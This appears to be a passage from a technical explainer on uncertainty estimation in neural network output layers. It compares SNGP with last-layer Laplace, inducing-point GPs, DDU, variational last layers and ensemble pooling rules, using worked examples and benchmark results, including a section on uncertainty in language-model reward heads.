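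Rank correlations also don't measure whether the variance has the right size. Wizgall and colleagues cite an earlier critique, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* by Postels and colleagues (2022), which found that single-pass methods can detect OOD inputs competitively and still be poorly calibrated when the data shift. In the CIFAR experiments of Liu and colleagues, spectral normalization made little difference to calibration on images with added noise, blur and similar damage. The ECE was 0.100 for DNN-GP and 0.099 for SNGP on CIFAR-10, and 0.059 and 0.060 respectively on CIFAR-100.

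The null result for ensembles applies when epistemic uncertainty comes only from disagreement between members. In an ensemble of SNGP models, each member also computes a posterior variance from its own features, and normalization could still improve that estimate.

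## Other output layers that give a variance in one pass

Several other output layers estimate uncertainty from the hidden representation h in a single pass through the network. In the table, d is the dimension of h, D is the number of random features, K is the number of classes and m is the number of inducing points.

| Output layer | Result for an input | Retraining | Matrix entries | Far from the data |
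|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | variance | usually the whole network | D² if the classes share a matrix, KD² otherwise | stays near or below the prior variance |
| Bayesian linear layer (last-layer Laplace) | variance | none | d² if the classes share a matrix, Kd² otherwise | grows with the squared length of h |
| Inducing-point GP (DUE) | variance | whole network | up to Km² | returns to the prior variance |
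| Class-wise Gaussians (DDU) | density score | only to constrain the hidden layers | Kd² | falls without limit |
| Variational last layer | variance | whole network or last layer only | Kd², or Kd with diagonal matrices | grows with the squared length of h |

### A Bayesian linear layer on the representation

The simplest alternative leaves out the cosines. The logit is hᵀβ, as in an ordinary dense layer, and the same Laplace approximation as before gives β a normal posterior. The variance of the logit is

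v(h) = hᵀΣh, where Σ = H⁻¹ and H = αI + Σᵢ wᵢhᵢhᵢᵀ

This method, known as last-layer Laplace, needs one pass over the training set and works on a network that is already trained. For BERT, H has 0.59 million entries, compared with 4.2 million for a layer with 2,048 random features. The method also has no length scale to choose.

Multiplying h by 10 multiplies this variance by 100, wherever the training examples lie, while the random-feature variance is bounded.

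The two layers can therefore rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose ten training examples have the representation (4, 0) and ten have (0, 4), with unit noise and a prior precision of 1. Then H is 161 times the identity, so the linear layer's variance is ‖h‖²/161. The last column gives the variance of a GP with an RBF kernel of amplitude 1 and length scale 1, which the random-feature layer approximates.

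| Representation | Linear layer | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), a training example | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| (0.5, 0.5), unfamiliar | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| (2.83, 2.83), unfamiliar | 0.099 | 1.00 |
| (40, 0), unfamiliar | 9.94 | 1.00 |

The linear layer gives the unfamiliar input at (0.5, 0.5) a variance 32 times lower than a training example's, while the RBF kernel gives it a variance 11 times higher. This matters if an unfamiliar image activates few of the learned features, because its representation vector is then short.

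Normalizing all representations to the same length removes this effect but not the whole problem. Rescaling the input at (0.5, 0.5) to length 4 moves it to (2.83, 2.83), where the linear layer's variance is the same as at the training examples. This happens because data that determine a linear function in two directions also determine it in every direction between them. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that such models, when trained in the usual way, can drastically underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce, including in gaps between training points. To remedy this, Lorsung trains the features through several auxiliary regressors that fit the data but extrapolate differently, then discards the regressors.

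A large variance does not necessarily give a classifier low confidence either. Suppose a binary classifier has the linear layer's variances above and a logit of 4 at (4, 0). At (40, 0) the logit is 40, and the mean-field formula reduces it only to 18, so the confidence rises from 0.98 to almost exactly 1. This happens because the logit and its standard deviation grow at the same rate. With an RBF kernel, the mean logit at (40, 0) returns to zero and the confidence falls to 0.5.

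### The linear head in reward models

A current use of this layer is in reward models, which score a language model's answers and learn from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. The probability that the first answer wins is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. *RewardUQ* (February 2026) compared four ways of attaching uncertainty to the scores:

- a Bayesian linear head on the embedding z from a frozen language model;
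- an ensemble of 20 small networks on the same kind of embedding;
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which adjust all layers of the language model;
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks before the final layer of a fine-tuned model.

The Bayesian head's precision matrix H sums the outer products of the differences z⁺ − z⁻ between preferred and rejected answers. The exact Laplace formula weights each pair by p(1 − p), but *RewardUQ* omits the weights because they would require recomputing the whole sum whenever new labels changed the head. The uncertainty of a score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

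The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 62,000 preference pairs, and also trained on two larger collections. They tested on the RewardBench dataset. Their main metric rewards confident correct choices and penalizes confident wrong ones. A choice is confident if the intervals around the two responses' scores do not overlap.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with frozen embeddings did much better on models that developers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. On general-purpose Qwen 3 models, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which also train the layers below the head. This fits the dependence on hidden representations described in the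 previous section.

The ranking also depends on the width of the intervals, which extend 0.5 standard deviations either side of the score for the Bayesian head and 2 for the small networks and dropout. Treating the two scores separately can greatly overstate the uncertainty of their difference. Suppose H is diagonal with entries 1 and 101, and two answers have embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1). Each score has a standard deviation of 3.0, almost all of it from the shared first coordinate. That coordinate cancels in the difference, which has a standard deviation of only 0.2, yet the scores must differ by 3.0 before the Bayesian head's intervals separate. None of the four methods uses random features, so the results don't show whether a bounded variance would help.

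Last-layer Laplace also needs the training examples, or at least the matrix computed from them. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that users of third-party reward models often lack these data. Their method lets the head's weights vary equally in every direction, which amounts to replacing Σ with a multiple of the identity. It needs no training data, but its uncertainty no longer depends on where those data lie.

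### Inducing-point GPs

An inducing-point GP on a network keeps the exact kernel and places its m learned points in the space of hidden representations. Let k be the column of kernel values between h(x) and these points, K_m the matrix of kernel values among them, and S the learned covariance of the function values there. The variance is

v(x) = σ² − kᵀK_m⁻¹k + kᵀK_m⁻¹SK_m⁻¹k

With one inducing point, σ² = 1 and S = 0.09, the variance is 0.09 at the point, 0.67 one length scale away and 1.00 three length scales away. This layer avoids variance starvation because k vanishes far from every inducing point, so the variance there returns to σ² even if more data shrinks S to zero.

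van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrated the difference on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training inputs. With 1,000 examples, SNGP's uncertainty was wide in the gap. With a million, it was as narrow there as on the data. Their own model, called DUE, had similar uncertainty in the gap at both sizes. Inducing points have a weakness of their own, which appeared in Liu and colleagues' regression test: the predictions depend on where the points end up.

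Training an inducing-point GP together with the network can itself cause feature collapse. The variational objective approximates the exact GP objective, which includes the complexity penalty −½ ln|K + s²I|. For two training examples with σ² = 1 and s² = 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 if their representations are far apart and 0.21 if they coincide. Giving them the same representation therefore improves this term by 0.88, and does not worsen the fit if their targets are equal.

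DUE counters this with residual connections and spectral normalization. Unlike SNGP, it also applies spectral normalization to the batch normalization layers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that these layers can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained residual networks, and that 95% of their channels stretch distances at least slightly. DUE sets its initial length scale to the average distance between the representations of a random subset of the data, and places its initial inducing points at cluster centers found by k-means.

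The whole network needs training with the new objective, but the extra computation can be small. On CIFAR-10, DUE used 10 inducing points and ran 3% slower than an ordinary network. Scaling to many classes is harder. With 1,000 classes, one inducing point per class and a separate covariance matrix S for each class, these matrices would have a billion entries in total, as many as the per-class matrices of a layer with 1,000 random features.

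### Gaussian densities fitted after training

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether SNGP needs its GP layer at all. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. One further pass over the training set then gives the mean μₖ and covariance Cₖ of the representations in each class. The density at a new input is

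q(h) = Σₖ πₖ · N(h; μₖ, Cₖ)

where πₖ is the share of class k in the training data. A low density marks an unfamiliar input. The entropy of the softmax probabilities separately measures ambiguity, and DDU relies on it only where the density is high.

If each class in the example with clusters at (4, 0) and (0, 4) has an identity covariance, the log density is −2.5 at a training example, −8.1 at (0.5, 0.5) and −650 at (40, 0). DDU therefore flags both unfamiliar inputs, including (0.5, 0.5), where the linear layer had almost no variance.

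However, a log density has no natural scale and is not a variance, so it cannot be used in the mean-field softmax or to widen an interval around a regression output. Mukhoti and colleagues also show that a single mixture of class densities may not be optimal for both density estimation and classification, which is why DDU keeps the softmax layer for its class probabilities.

The separate covariances take a lot of memory when there are many classes. A ResNet-50, whose representations have 2,048 dimensions, needs 4.2 billion entries for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or about 17 GB at 4 bytes each. There may also be too few examples to estimate the covariances. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a class's covariance in the 640 dimensions of a Wide ResNet has no inverse unless the program adds something to its diagonal. A covariance shared by all classes avoids both problems, but Mukhoti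 and colleagues found that it was worse at detecting OOD inputs, except on SVHN.

The ImageNet experiments used ImageNet-O as the OOD set. Its images were selected to make classifiers confidently wrong, which puts any score based on confidence at a disadvantage. With a ResNet-50, DDU had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.514 for softmax entropy and 0.624 for the better of two scores from a three-member ensemble. With a VGG-16, which has no skip connections, DDU's AUROC fell to 0.543, below the 0.606 of the ensemble's better score. Fitting the densities requires no retraining, but how well they detect OOD inputs depends on the network.

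DDU also did well at choosing which examples to label. In one experiment, the pool held 1,000 clear handwritten digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU, which selected examples by density, reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while a network that selected by softmax entropy never got much above 50%. SNGP, which selected by predictive entropy, also did significantly worse than DDU. Ambiguous digits have high entropy, so selecting by entropy favors examples whose labels do little to improve the network.

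### Variational last layers

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, return to a linear layer on h, with variance hᵀSₖh for class k, but learn Sₖ by gradient descent. For T training examples, their classifier maximizes the average of

hᵀβ_y − ln Σₖ exp(hᵀβₖ + ½hᵀSₖh)

minus 1/T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Here y is the true class, βₖ is now the posterior mean of the weights, and the formula omits an optional noise term. Variance on a training example lowers the first part of the objective, so training reduces Sₖ in the directions the data occupy. The divergence keeps it close to the prior elsewhere.

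For fixed representations and a prior precision α, setting the derivative with respect to Sₖ to zero gives

Sₖ⁻¹ = αI + Σᵢ qᵢₖhᵢhᵢᵀ

where qᵢₖ is the softmax of the terms inside the exponential. This differs from the Laplace formula in an important way. An example that the network assigns to its class with q = 0.999 has a weight of 0.999 in that class's matrix, whereas the Laplace weight p(1 − p) would be about 0.001. Well-fitted examples therefore still reduce the variance of their own class. The larger weight comes from the objective, which is only a lower bound on the true one, so it isn't evidence that the smaller variance is more accurate. In regression the bound can be exact, and for fixed representations and noise the best S is the ordinary Bayesian posterior covariance.

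Far from the data, the variance still grows with the squared length of h, as with last-layer Laplace. A full matrix for each class needs Kd² operations per prediction. Diagonal matrices reduce this to Kd, the same order as a dense layer. The diagonal version therefore scales to thousands of classes, but it ignores correlations between features.

Users can train the layer with the rest of the network, or add it to a trained network and train only the layer. Harrison and colleagues tested variational layers on movie reviews, using frozen features from the language model OPT-175B. With few training reviews, the layers had clearly lower NLL and ECE than a small ordinary network on the same features. A later paper on these layers is *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026).

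Harrison and colleagues also tried a generative version that, like DDU, models each class's representations as a normal distribution, but learns the distributions as part of the classifier. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was 0.804. Re-estimating the covariances after training raised this to 0.893, which supports separating density estimation from classification, as DDU does.

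### Comparisons with SNGP

Two of these papers compare their methods with SNGP on the same Wide ResNet architecture. Each cell gives the alternative's AUROC, then SNGP's AUROC from the same paper.

| Alternative | Source | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | Mukhoti and colleagues, 2023 | 0.979 / 0.940 | 0.913 / 0.911 | 0.875 / 0.857 |
| Last-layer Laplace | Harrison and colleagues, 2024 | 0.965 / 0.960 | 0.898 / 0.902 | 0.834 / 0.846 |
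| Variational layer, full training | Harrison and colleagues, 2024 | 0.969 / 0.960 | 0.900 / 0.902 | 0.849 / 0.846 |

DDU's lead on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the only large one. It would shrink by half with the SNGP score of 0.960 that Liu and colleagues reported for the same task in 2022. The two teams' SNGP results differ by 0.020, which is more than any difference in the last two rows. The SNGP figures in those rows match the 2022 paper to three decimal places, so Harrison and colleagues probably copied them instead of training SNGP again.

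The methods differ more clearly in calibration. Last-layer Laplace had an ECE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10, better than SNGP's 0.017. On CIFAR-100 its ECE was 0.210, compared with 0.030 for SNGP and 0.107 for the ordinary network. A poorly scaled variance could cause such poor calibration. The variational layer was slightly worse calibrated than SNGP on both datasets, with ECEs of 0.022 and 0.040, but about half a percentage point more accurate.

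Van Amersfoort and colleagues claimed in 2021 that DUE outperformed every other single-pass method on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They reported an AUROC of 0.958 for DUE and only 0.876 for a similar GP model without constraints on its hidden layers. That model used a VGG-19 instead of a Wide ResNet, so the constraints may not explain the whole difference. In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported a slightly higher AUROC of 0.960 for SNGP.

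In all of these papers, the researchers chose the scores and the baselines for their own method, and sometimes trained the baselines too. DDU's density was compared with SNGP's predictive entropy, and the variational layer's detection score was its largest softmax probability. These comparisons therefore don't show how well SNGP's posterior variance would detect the same inputs if used as the score.

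## Combining the layer with an ensemble

All the output layers described so far compute their variance from one learned representation, so none of them can detect feature collapse. An ensemble of networks with random-feature layers learns several representations. Each member supplies a mean and a posterior variance, so the ensemble has two measures of uncertainty. The within-member variance is the average of the members' posterior variances, and the between-member variance is the variance of their means.

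### What each kind of variance detects

The earlier example of feature collapse shows how the two measures work together. The hidden layers discarded the second coordinate, so the unfamiliar input (0, 50) received the same mean (0.90) and variance (0.09) as a training example.

If four of five members discard the second coordinate and the fifth keeps it, the fifth gives (0, 50) a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.00. The within-member variance rises to 0.27 and the between-member variance to 0.13, for a total of 0.40. If all five discard the second coordinate, the within-member variance is 0.09 and the between-member variance is zero, so the ensemble is as wrong as a single network that discards it.

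The posterior variance helps in the opposite case, when the members keep an unfamiliar input separate from the training data but agree on its prediction. The dense ensemble's members agreed like this on the OOD cloud in the two-ovals experiment. With a GP layer, each member can have a high variance there even if all the means are the same.

Liu and colleagues describe distance awareness and ensembling as complementary, and recommend an ensemble of SNGP models when resources permit. The ensemble helps more if its members fail on different inputs, but their failures are probably correlated because the training loss rewards all of them for discarding the same differences between inputs.

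### Three pooling rules

Let m_b and v_b be the mean and variance that member b gives to a logit, and let M be the number of members. The SNGP ensemble averages probabilities:

1. Each member computes its logits and its posterior variance.
2. The program applies the mean-field softmax to each member's logits and variance, which gives that member's softened probabilities.
3. It averages the M sets of probabilities.

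Another option is to pick a member at random, draw logits from that member's normal distribution, apply the softmax, and average the probabilities over many such samples. The sampled logits follow a mixture of M normal distributions, and the averaged probabilities approach the mean of the members' exact expected probabilities as the number of samples grows. The two rules therefore differ only through sampling noise and the error of the mean-field formula. Sampling is more useful when a user needs the whole distribution, for example to find the chance that a regression output exceeds a limit.

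Eschenhagen and colleagues proposed a mixture of Laplace approximations for neural networks in 2021, with one around each independently trained network. An SNGP ensemble has the same form, but its normal distributions cover only the output weights.

The remaining rule adds the variances. A draw from member b has an expected square of v_b + m_b². Averaging this over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean m̄ gives

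V = (1/M) · Σ v_b + (1/M) · Σ (m_b − m̄)²

This is the law of total variance. The first term is the within-member variance and the second is the between-member variance. For regression, V gives an interval around m̄ directly. For classification, the program can soften m̄ once, using V as the variance.

Pooling logits in this way has two weaknesses in classification. The first is that one extreme member can outweigh all the others. Suppose four members give a binary logit of 3, the fifth gives −20, and each has a variance of 0.5. Averaging the softened probabilities gives class 1 a probability of 0.75. The mean logit is −1.6 and the pooled variance V is 85, so softening the mean gives class 1 a probability of 0.43 and reverses the prediction.

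The other weakness is that adding a constant to all of a member's logits shifts its means without changing its probabilities. Two members with logits of (2, 0) and (5, 3) give the same probabilities, yet the between-member variance of each logit is 2.25. Subtracting each member's average logit first removes this spurious variance.

### Two inputs with five members

Suppose five ensemble members produce binary logits of 2.0, 2.4, 1.6, 2.2 and 1.8 for input A, each with a variance of 0.5. For input B, they produce logits of 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0, each with a variance of 4.0.

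| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Within-member variance | 0.50 | 4.000 |
| Between-member variance | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Total variance | 0.58 | 4.004 |
| Probability of class 1, ignoring the posterior variances | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Probability of class 1, averaging softened probabilities | 0.86 | 0.87 |

B has a higher total variance than A, even though its between-member variance is only a twentieth of A's. Disagreement alone would therefore make B look like the safer prediction. An ensemble of dense networks with the same logits would have given B 95% confidence, with no sign of a problem.

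Softening the mean logit with the total variance also gives 0.86 and 0.87 here. The pooling rules differ noticeably only when the members disagree strongly, as in the example with the extreme member.

### What the total variance leaves out

In *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models*, Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues (2026) use the total-variance formula in models of delayed effects, such as the effect of a hot day on deaths over the following weeks. They train three networks from different random starts and fit a last-layer Laplace approximation to each. The networks learn their features instead of using random cosines, but the formula also applies to random-feature layers.

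The within-member term should not be divided by the number of members, M. That division would be right for the average of M independent estimates, but these members all learn from the same data. For input B, it would reduce the within-member variance from 4.0 to 0.8 with five members and to 0.04 with a hundred, without any new data.

The shared data also limit how well the between-member variance measures sampling error, the amount by which a prediction would change if the training set were a different sample from the same source. If some training examples are mislabeled, all members learn from the same wrong labels and may agree on the wrong answer. The posterior variance covers part of the sampling error, because it estimates how far the output weights could move without contradicting the data. Neither variance covers how the hidden layers would have differed with other data, except where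 the members happen to disagree. Helmersson and colleagues therefore say that V is neither the sampling variance of the ensemble's mean nor the full posterior uncertainty about the representation.

With few members, the between-member variance is also a poor estimate of the variance over all possible random starts. It is too low on average, at (M − 1)/M of that variance, which is two thirds for three members and 90% for ten. It is also noisy. If the members' means are normally distributed, its relative standard error is √(2/(M − 1)), or 100% for three members, 71% for five and 47% for ten.

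Helmersson and colleagues tested their intervals on four artificial problems with known answers, using 200 datasets for each. Adding the between-member variance raised the coverage of the 95% intervals, meaning the share that contained the true value, on all four problems. It could not have lowered coverage, because it widens each interval without moving its center. A harder test that modeled five exposures at once is more informative. In that test, the intervals for the four exposures with a real effect still contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The total variance was too small or the estimates were biased, but there was no sign that adding the two terms had made the intervals too wide.

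### Possible double-counting

The posterior variance describes uncertainty about the output weights for a given representation, and the between-member variance describes how the mean changes from one representation to another. In principle, adding them counts no uncertainty twice, but in practice the two can overlap.

One cause of double-counted variance is incomplete training of the output weights β. With the hidden layers fixed and a penalty on β, the loss has a single minimum, so fully trained output weights do not depend on their starting values. Without the penalty, gradient descent leaves β at its random starting value in every direction of feature space that the data do not constrain, and the posterior variance is high in these same directions. If the starting weights and the prior both have a variance of 1, the members' disagreement in such a direction contributes 1 and the posterior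 variance contributes another 1, so the total is twice what it should be.

Another cause is the random features. If each member draws its own W and b, two members with identical hidden representations still disagree, because each approximates the kernel with a different error. Far from the data in the two-point GP example, this error shifted the mean by about 0.04 with 1,024 features and 0.17 with 64. These shifts would add about 0.002 and 0.03, respectively, to the between-member variance, compared with the GP's own variance of 1.00. With the usual number of features, the overlap is small in this example.

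If all members use the same W and b, they are more likely to share the error, so the error remains but no longer shows up as disagreement between them. Separate draws of W and b are preferable because averaging the members then reduces the error.

### Disagreement from random features alone

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied ensembles whose members differ only in their random features. Each member is a regression model with more features D than training examples N and little or no penalty on its weights. They prove that, without a penalty, the average prediction of infinitely many such members equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. The variance among members is therefore the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model.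 It measures how much the prediction would change with more features, not with more data.

In one special case the two are related. If the features behave like independent draws from a Gaussian process, then

variance among members = r(x) · yᵀK⁻¹y / (D − N − 1)

where r(x) is the noise-free posterior variance of the GP, K is the kernel matrix and y holds the training targets. The variance among members then ranks inputs in the same order as the posterior variance, but on a different scale. For the two-point example without noise, yᵀK⁻¹y is 2.31, so with 1,024 features the variance among members is only 0.0023 times the posterior variance. Multiplying the targets by 10 would multiply the variance among members by 100 and leave the posterior variance unchanged.

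With other features, even the order can differ. Dern and colleagues fitted models with 200 rectifier features to six training points. The variance among these models had a clearly different shape across the input range from the posterior variance of the corresponding GP.

The theorem does not directly cover an SNGP ensemble, because the members have different hidden layers and the condition D > N fails on CIFAR-10, where the layer has 1,024 features and there are 50,000 training images. However, Dern and colleagues cite similar evidence from full networks. Abe and colleagues found in 2022 that an ensemble's variance at a given input correlated strongly with the improvement expected from a larger network. This is a reason to keep the posterior variance in the sum, since disagreement between members is not a reliable substitute for it.

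### Why pooling can make an ensemble underconfident

An ensemble's confidence is the largest of its averaged probabilities. It can't exceed the average of the members' confidences, and it is lower whenever members prefer different classes. But the ensemble is usually more accurate than a single member. Suppose each member is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 0.80, and the ensemble is right 84% of the time. The ensemble's average confidence is at most 0.80, which is at least 0.04 below its accuracy.

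Dense networks tend to be overconfident, so this drop in confidence often improves their calibration. Members with a tuned GP layer may already be well calibrated, and averaging then makes the ensemble underconfident. Liu and colleagues report that on ImageNet, ensembling lowered the ECE of dense networks from 0.032 to 0.017 but raised that of SNGP from 0.013 to 0.039.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the other figures indicate that the ensemble was underconfident on average. A single SNGP network had an accuracy of 76.1%. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so the network's average confidence was at most 77.4%. If the ensemble's members resembled these single networks, the ensemble's average confidence was also at most 77.4%, which is below its accuracy of 78.1%. On genomic sequences the ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.049, and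 the same calculation points to underconfidence, though by a margin no larger than the reported variation in accuracy.

Running one SNGP network repeatedly with dropout had a larger effect on CIFAR-100. Accuracy stayed at 80.3%, but the ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.128. The ECE was slightly lower on corrupted images, at 0.116, which again suggests underconfidence, because an overconfident network's ECE normally increases on such images. This result contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that ensembling SNGP by either method improved all metrics on the CIFAR datasets.

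Tuning each member separately makes the problem worse. A single member's held-out loss reflects all of its errors, including those from its random initialization. Choosing the kernel amplitude to minimize this loss therefore increases the posterior variance to cover these errors, and pooling the members then counts the initialization errors again as disagreement.

For example, suppose each member's binary logit equals the correct logit plus an independent error of variance 2.5, so the best posterior variance for a single member is also 2.5. Five members have an average logit of 3.0 and a typical between-member variance of 2.0. Softening each member's prediction and averaging the results gives a probability of about 0.86. But the average of five independent logits has an error variance of 0.5, so the probability should be 0.94. Real members also share some errors, so the right value would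 be below 0.94.

The remedy is to tune after pooling:

1. Compute every member's logits and posterior variance once on a held-out set.
2. For each candidate value of λ, the factor that multiplies the variance in the mean-field softmax, soften all members and average their probabilities.
3. Choose the value with the lowest NLL for the averaged probabilities.

Tuning the kernel amplitude instead would require retraining all M members for each new value. If the ensemble is underconfident even with λ = 0, reducing the variance cannot help further, and the program must enlarge the logits by dividing them by a temperature below 1.

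### Cheaper ensembles

Most of the computation in an ensemble goes into the hidden layers, so cheaper versions share some or all of them.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Each forward pass switches off different units, which changes the hidden representation and therefore the mean and variance. All passes share one precision matrix. This matrix should be computed from features with dropout on, because otherwise those features differ systematically from the ones used at prediction time.

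BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives each member its own version of a shared weight matrix. In every layer, each member learns two vectors, r and s, and multiplies the shared weight in row i and column j by rᵢsⱼ. A matrix with 640 rows and columns has 409,600 shared weights, and each member adds 1,280. Members compute different representations, so each needs its own forward pass and should have its own output weights and precision matrix. Plex, which Tran and colleagues published in 2022, extends large pretrained vision and language models with BatchEnsemble and last layers designed to estimate uncertainty, including a GP layer.

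Placing several random-feature layers on one network requires even less computation. One layer adds about 0.2% to the computation of the BERT model, so ten would add about 2%. But all the layers receive the same hidden representation, so they still can't detect an unfamiliar input that the network maps close to its training data. The layers disagree because their random features differ, as in the ensembles that Dern and colleagues studied, so their disagreement gives no information about the representation. The main benefit of using several layers is a smaller approximation error.

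A single wider layer also reduces that error but takes more memory. The covariance matrices of ten layers with 1,024 features each have 10.5 million entries in total, while the matrix of one layer with 10,240 features has 105 million. But the wider layer is less prone to variance starvation because the data constrain a smaller share of its directions.

### Gaussian processes on several layers of one network

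Representations can also come from different depths of the same network. In *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) fit one GP to each of several hidden layers of a trained network. They argue that collapse tends to happen near the output, so inputs that coincide in the last hidden layer may still be distinct in an earlier one. Their method, the deep Vecchia ensemble, needs no spectral normalization or retraining.

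Its GPs use the Vecchia approximation, which computes each prediction from a small number of nearby training examples instead of the whole dataset. The procedure is:

1. Run the training set through the network once and store the representations from each chosen layer.
2. Fit a separate GP to each layer's representations, with the original targets.
3. Run a new input through the network once and find its nearest training examples in each layer.
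4. Compute a mean μₖ and a variance vₖ for layer k from those neighbors alone.
5. Combine the layers with

1/v = Σ βₖ/vₖ and μ = v · Σ βₖμₖ/vₖ

where the weights βₖ add up to 1 and are larger for layers with lower variance.

This rule, a product of experts, behaves very differently from the law of total variance. Suppose an early layer keeps the unfamiliar input (0, 50) apart from the data and gives it a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.00. A later layer collapses it onto a training example and gives it a mean of 0.90 and a variance of 0.09. With equal weights, the product has a variance of 0.17, close to that of the later layer, while the law of total variance gives 0.75. Giving more weight to the layer with the lower variance would reduce the product's variance further.

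Jimenez and Katzfuss answer that collapsed layers get less weight. If a layer merges training inputs with different targets, its GP can fit them only with a large noise variance, which raises vₖ. This helps when collapse harms the fit to the training data, but not when a layer merges an unfamiliar input with training examples that it fits well, which is the usual problem in OOD detection.

The combined variance also doesn't depend on the means. If two layers predict 0 and 10, each with a variance of 1, the product has a variance of 1, while the law of total variance gives 26. Jimenez and Katzfuss say that their rule captures disagreement between layers, but it can do so only indirectly, through the distances to the neighbors in each layer.

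Earlier layers help with prediction. On an artificial problem in which a small network merged inputs with different targets, the method reduced the mean squared error from 0.065 to 0.018. It also improved the predictions of Chemformer, a pretrained model of molecules, on three chemical datasets, for example reducing the root-mean-square error for solubility in water from 0.57 to 0.35. These tests show that earlier layers contain useful information that the network's output layer does not use, but they do not measure OOD detection.

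The method needs the training data at prediction time, and the combination rule assumes regression with normally distributed noise. The computation for each layer and input grows with the cube of the number of neighbors, so 200 neighbors require on the order of 8 million operations, plus the neighbor search.

### Training, memory and prediction costs

The table gives costs relative to one ordinary network, for M members, S dropout runs or L hidden layers.

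| Method | Training runs | Memory | Forward passes per input | Source of varied representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with a random-feature layer | 1 | 1 network, 1 covariance matrix | 1 | none |
| Random-feature layer with dropout | 1 | 1 network, 1 covariance matrix | S | random masks |
| BatchEnsemble with random-feature layers | 1 | slightly more than 1 network, M covariance matrices | M | small changes to shared weights |
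| M random-feature layers on one network | 1 | 1 network, M covariance matrices | 1 | none |
| Deep Vecchia ensemble | none for a trained network, plus L GP fits | 1 network, L sets of training representations | 1, plus L neighbor searches | depth in the network |
| Deep ensemble of dense networks | M | M networks | M | separate training |
| Deep ensemble with random-feature layers | M | M networks, M covariance matrices | M | separate training |

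In an ensemble of BERT models, the GP layers add the same 0.2% to each member's computation but a larger percentage to its memory. With one shared covariance matrix, W, β and Σ together have about 6 million entries per member, equal to 7% of the number of weights in BERT's twelve layers (85 million).

Adding random-feature layers to a planned deep ensemble changes the compute it needs very little. An SNGP ensemble, however, loses the computational advantage that SNGP was designed to offer.

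## Out-of-distribution detection and calibration in benchmarks

Liu and colleagues (2022) tested dense and SNGP networks, each alone and in an ensemble. Their results therefore show how much SNGP and ensembling each contribute separately and whether the two gains are additive.

### Four combinations on CIFAR

For the CIFAR tests, Liu and colleagues trained Wide ResNet 28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with ten members per ensemble, and averaged the results over ten seeds. They used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, for far OOD inputs and the other CIFAR dataset for near ones. The detection score was the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's confidence, and a lower score meant that an input was more likely to be OOD. The table gives the AUROC.

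| Training data, OOD data | Dense | SNGP | Dense ensemble | SNGP ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN (far) | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN (far) | 0.799 | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.819 |

Replacing a dense network with SNGP raised the AUROC mainly on the far tests, by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.006 on the near tests. Ensembling dense networks helped more on the near tests, where it raised the AUROC by 0.020, compared with 0.007 on the far tests. The largest single gain was from 0.799 to 0.846, which reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs from about 20% to 15%.

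The layer improves AUROC almost as much in an ensemble as in a single network. Switching the ensemble members from dense to SNGP raised AUROC by 0.020 and 0.026 on the far tests, and by 0.006 and 0.005 on the near ones. The SNGP ensemble had the highest AUROC in three of the four tests. In the fourth, CIFAR-100 against SVHN, it scored 0.008 below a single SNGP network, but results for single networks varied by about 0.02 on that test.

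This pattern fits the earlier argument that dense members disagree mainly near their decision boundaries. Images from the other CIFAR dataset resemble the training classes, so many of them probably fall near a boundary, whereas house numbers can fall far from all boundaries. However, ensembling also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.4% to 82.5%, while SNGP reached 80.3%. The ensemble's advantage on images from the other CIFAR dataset may therefore come partly from classifying similar objects better.

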